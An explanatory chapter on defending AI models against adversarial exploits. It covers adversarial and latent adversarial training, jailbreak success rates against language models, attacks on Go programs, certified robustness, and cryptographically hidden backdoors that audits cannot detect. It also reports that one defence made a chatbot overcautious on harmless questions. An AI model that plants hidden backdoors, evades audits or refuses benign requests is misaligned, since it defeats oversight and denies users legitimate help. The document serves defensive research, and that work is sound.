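Developers have the weights of their own models, so they can run any search an attacker can, and run it first. They could then train the model to respond correctly to every exploit they find, search again, and repeat this until they find none. This plan works only if training on some exploits also fixes the many that nobody has found, and if a search that finds nothing means few are left.

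### Training on what the search finds

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write this plan, called adversarial training, as

min_θ E[ max_δ L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The symbols mean the same as in the PGD formula. The inner part is an attack, which searches within the perturbation budget for the change δ that raises the loss most. E averages that loss over the training images, and the outer part adjusts the weights to lower the average.

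Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with PGD, typically in ten steps. They repeat the search for every batch of images because the weights have changed since the last one. A training step therefore takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. If the inner search is too weak, training can lower the loss by masking the gradient that the search relies on, as happened with thermometer encoding.

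Mądry and colleagues trained a network in 2017 that kept 45.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs under 20 steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% at the same budget under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and 93.68% on unaltered photographs. They first trained many smaller networks to learn how best to divide compute between a larger network and more images. Their final network trained on 500 million image samples, most of them artificial, but the attacks still succeeded on many test photographs.

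More compute would help only slowly. The trends Bartoldson and colleagues fitted level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best graphics processors of the time. Training their best network took a little over 10²¹ operations.

Some of the remaining failures are not really exploits. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to label the 2,629 altered photographs that the network got wrong. By the team's criterion, the original object was no longer recognisable in 727 of them. For 39% of those 727, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. Excluding all 727 raises the network's accuracy to 79.49%, compared with an estimated 96.46% for people. The panel was tiny, and the human figure assumes that people would have labelled every other photograph correctly.

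Published results have hardly changed since. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined 186 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard whose newest entry dates from 2024. The best network's accuracy under attack is 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and 62.12% on ImageNet, where the attack budget is half as large. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs, with the 30 ImageNet networks scoring an average of 8.5 percentage points below ordinary networks of the same design.

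### Attacks the training left out

The formula covers only the changes that its inner search explores, and an attacker can use others. *MixAT* (2025) shows this on Zephyr-7B, an open chatbot. The table gives the share of requests on which each attack succeeded, and the last column gives the share on which at least one attack from a wider set succeeded. The test used only 40 requests, so each one changes a result by 2.5 percentage points.

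| What the model trained on | GCG suffixes | Persuasive rewording | At least one attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 85% | 87.5% | 100% |
| GCG suffixes | 0% | 65% | 77.5% |
| Persuasive rewordings | 55% | 2.5% | 77.5% |
| Rewordings with altered embeddings | 12.5% | 0% | 15% |

The two middle models were almost immune to the attack they had trained on, but an attacker who could switch methods could break either of them on 77.5% of requests. Testing only the attack used in training would have made the models seem much safer than they were.

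The last row is *MixAT*'s own method, which rewords a request and then uses gradient search to alter the embeddings of its tokens. The method gave considerable protection against GCG without training on any GCG suffixes, so protection can extend to attacks not used in training if the training attacks are varied enough. It also made the model more cautious, and the model's score on a test of harmless questions that sound harmful fell from 98.8% to 74%.

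Adversarial training against one kind of attack can make other kinds more effective. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, trained an ImageNet classifier against small pixel changes and then tested it with 18 other kinds of attack. Most of the versions they saved during training did worse against these attacks than the original classifier. Casper and colleagues think such networks partly memorise the attacks they train on, or learn superficial signs of them. Wu and Hilton likewise say that protection against one search method generally transfers weakly to others.

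### Attacking the activations instead

One way to cover more failures is to train against latent space attacks, which overwrite activations partway through the network. If f is the part of the network before that point and g is the part after it, latent adversarial training minimises

E[ max_δ L(g(f(x) + δ), y) ]

The toy network that told threes from sevens shows why this gives an attacker more freedom. Its pixels, a and b, lie between 0 and 1, and its middle units compute 2a − b and a + b. The picture that most favours "seven" has a = 1 and b = 0, which sets the units to 2 and 1 and gives a logit of 3 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 4. An attacker who can set the middle units directly could choose 2 and 0, which no picture produces, and get a logit of 6.

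If no change to a model's activations within the allowed range causes a failure, then no input whose activations stay within that range can cause one. Resisting an attack on activations is therefore stronger evidence of safety than resisting the same search over inputs. Failing under an attack on activations is weaker evidence of danger, because there may be no input that produces the activations that caused the failure.

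Activations can also change by small amounts, so PGD works on them even in a language model. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo et al., 2024) added attacks on activations and embeddings to the safety training of Llama-3-8B. GCG's success rate fell from 19.7% to 0.9%. The success rate of prompts rewritten by another language model fell from 8.9% to 3.3%, whereas ordinary refusal training raised it to 14.3%. On Llama 2, training on GCG suffixes took over 700 times as many passes through the model as this method. The team still found prompts by hand that got past the defense.

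The stronger evidence covers only activation changes within the budget, and only if the search there is thorough. A real prompt may move the activations much further. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) adds that current methods explore only straight-line changes close to each activation, while real jailbreaks probably follow more complicated shapes. *MixAT* tested a published Llama-3-8B model with latent training and found that 40% of requests succeeded under at least one attack. The figure was 67.5% for a version that *MixAT* retrained and 90% for the undefended model.

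*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether attacks on a model's internals can predict failures that input searches would find. It used 65 versions of Llama-3-8B trained to forget hazardous biology. Attacks on activations tended to do well on the same versions as attacks on inputs. Brief fine-tuning gave the most cautious estimate. It recovered at least as much knowledge as the best of five input attacks on 64 of the 65 versions, and at least as much as a secret attack from the UK AI Security Institute on 60. Fine-tuning also tended to beat the input attacks on nine models trained to refuse requests, but nine were too few to show a reliable correlation.

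### Whether larger models have fewer exploits

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) tested attacks on models with 7.6 million to about 14 billion parameters, mostly on classification tasks where the right answer is clear. Without safety training, larger models were harder to fool on some tasks but not on others. GCG fooled the smallest model on almost every film review and the 12-billion-parameter model on less than 20%. On spam detection, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million.

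Adversarial training was more dependable. On several tasks, five rounds cut GCG's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer examples but more compute to reach a given level of robustness. They were also more robust to slight changes in the attack. All the models were trained against attacks that added text at the end of a prompt. The larger ones kept most of their protection when the attacker put the text a little earlier, but no model reliably resisted text placed at the beginning.

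Howe and colleagues also compared how much compute attackers and defenders need. Whenever a defender doubled the compute used for adversarial training, an attacker could keep succeeding 2% of the time by using more compute, but less than twice as much. Attackers had this advantage at every model size tested, but it shrank as models got larger. If that trend continues, attacking will eventually take more compute than defending. That forecast extends well beyond the models they tested, and it assumes that the attacker uses the kind of attack the defender trained against.

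### Go programs, repaired and attacked again

Go should be a favourable case for a defender, because each turn offers a limited set of moves, the rules decide who has won, and the programs are far stronger than any human. After Wang and colleagues published their ring attack, KataGo's developer began some of its training games from ring positions. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two of their own. For the first, they had an attacker and KataGo take turns training against each other for nine rounds. For the second, they trained a new program built on a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network.

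The first two defences worked against the attacks used in their training. After training on ring positions, KataGo never lost to the original attacker, and in the nine-round experiment each new version usually beat every earlier attacker. The table shows how the new attackers that Tseng and colleagues trained performed.

| Defence | New attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
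| Training on ring positions | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, later version | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring with many capturable stones | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Ring in a crowded position | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones in a position where the rule against repeating a board position stops it from recapturing. The other attacks are variations on the ring. People find these variations about equally easy to defend against, but the programs seem to have learned each one separately rather than learning what they have in common.

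The defences made attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of its games won only 4% when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. But training that attacker took less than 5% of the compute used to train the defended program, and training the attacker that won 42% took 26%. None of the attackers could read the weights or compute gradients, so these results may understate what a white-box attacker could do.

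Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little compute, and they think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust. The main obstacle was finding the attacks, which took 18 times as much compute as training the defender. They suggest that attacks on activations could speed up this search, which would be one way for defenders to benefit from having the weights.

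### Guarantees that need no search

A certificate is a proof that no change up to a certain size can alter a classifier's answer, whatever search an attacker uses. Randomised smoothing provides one by making many copies of an image, adding random noise to each, classifying them all and returning the most common label. Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a noisy copy gets the winning label with a probability of at least p, where p is more than a half. The result of the vote then can't change within a straight-line (L2) distance of

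R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the same function as in the formula for the spheres. Changing the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. In the worst case, the copies that get other labels all lie beyond a flat boundary, and the change moves the cloud straight towards it. The boundary starts Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from the centre of the cloud, and the vote is tied when the centre reaches it.

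*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses noise with σ = 0.25 and 10,000 copies of each CIFAR-10 photograph, and allows a 0.1% chance that the sample is misleading. If the model labels 9,600 copies "cat", p is at least about 95.3%, so Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.68 and R is 0.25 × 1.68 = 0.42. A change of that size, spread evenly over the photograph's 3,072 values, alters each by about 2/255, a quarter of the budget in the adversarial training results. Even if the model labelled all 10,000 copies "cat", R would be only 0.80.

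The certificate applies to the vote, which takes 10,000 runs of the network, and not to the network's answer on a single image. It guarantees that the label stays the same, but that label could be wrong. It also doesn't cover changes larger than R, such as a rotation, a sticker or the baseball that changed the label from grey whale to shark. Text has no equally natural measure of distance.

Other certified networks avoid the noise by limiting how fast their output can change as the input changes. *LipNeXt* (2026) lists an earlier network of this kind that classified 73.3% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly and had certificates for 47.1% at a distance of 0.42. *LipNeXt* improves on nearly all earlier results. But with extra training data, making the network larger raised its ordinary accuracy and lowered the share of images with certificates.

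### Exploits that no audit could detect

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that an audit can miss a backdoor, an exploit that someone plants during training, even when the auditor has all the weights. In their constructions, a dishonest trainer keeps a secret key and can use it to alter any input slightly to get a chosen answer.

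One way to backdoor any classifier is to add a hidden check for a digital signature, a code that proves who sent a message. An auditor who can only submit inputs can't forge a signature, so they will never trigger the backdoor, but someone who reads the network could notice the check.

The stronger construction hides the backdoor even from someone with the weights and the training data. It applies to networks in which the first layer is random and only the last layer is trained. The trainer draws the random weights from a distribution that differs slightly from the usual one and contains a secret pattern. Telling the two distributions apart would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. As a result, a network can have an exploit close to every input and still be indistinguishable from a robust one by any efficient test.

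The proof assumes a dishonest trainer who controls the random numbers, an auditor with limited computing power, and a problem that is as hard as cryptographers believe. It shows that such models can exist, but not that ordinary training produces them. The planted exploits are hard to find because the trainer used cryptography to hide them. Ordinary exploits lack this protection, and gradient search often finds them quickly. The stronger construction also doesn't directly cover today's language models, which learn the weights in all their layers.

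A defender can sometimes remove a less carefully hidden backdoor without finding it. Sheshadri and colleagues used latent adversarial training to weaken backdoors in language models without knowing their triggers. But Casper and colleagues found that under some settings both ordinary and latent adversarial training made a language model more responsive to its trigger.

### Sparse or dense

Security researchers ask whether the flaws in a piece of software are sparse or dense. Suppose a program has 20 flaws and its developer fixes ten. If an attacker was relying on one of the 20, picked at random, there is a 50% chance that it no longer works. If the program had a million flaws, that chance would be one in 100,000. Finding and fixing flaws is worthwhile when they are sparse. When they are dense, the developer would do better to limit the damage an exploit can cause, for example by giving the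 software fewer permissions.

*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) describes a way to test this for software by checking whether, after one exploit has failed, a different one succeeds against the same unchanged program. The Go experiments tested AI models in a similar way, and each time a new attack worked.

Whether an AI model's flaws can all be found and removed depends on whether a flaw means a failing input or its underlying cause. Failing inputs are often numerous, and thousands of suffixes can each make Llama 2 comply with the same request. There could still be few causes, since most of the new Go attacks exploited the same weakness with rings. After nine rounds of training, KataGo could handle many kinds of ring but still had that underlying weakness.

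Nobody has counted the causes of exploits in a large model, so it isn't known whether they are sparse or dense. If they are sparse, identifying them has lasting value, because correcting one also removes exploits that nobody has found. White-box access is especially useful for identifying causes, as it was in explaining why CLIP misread images with written labels. If the causes are dense, as they might be if exploits come from small overlaps among thousands of features, correcting them one at a time will achieve little. It might then be better to reduce all failures together, for example by training the model to minimise an estimated failure probability, as Wu and Hilton propose. Searching would still show how much effort it takes to find the next exploit, and defences can increase that effort even when they can't remove every exploit.
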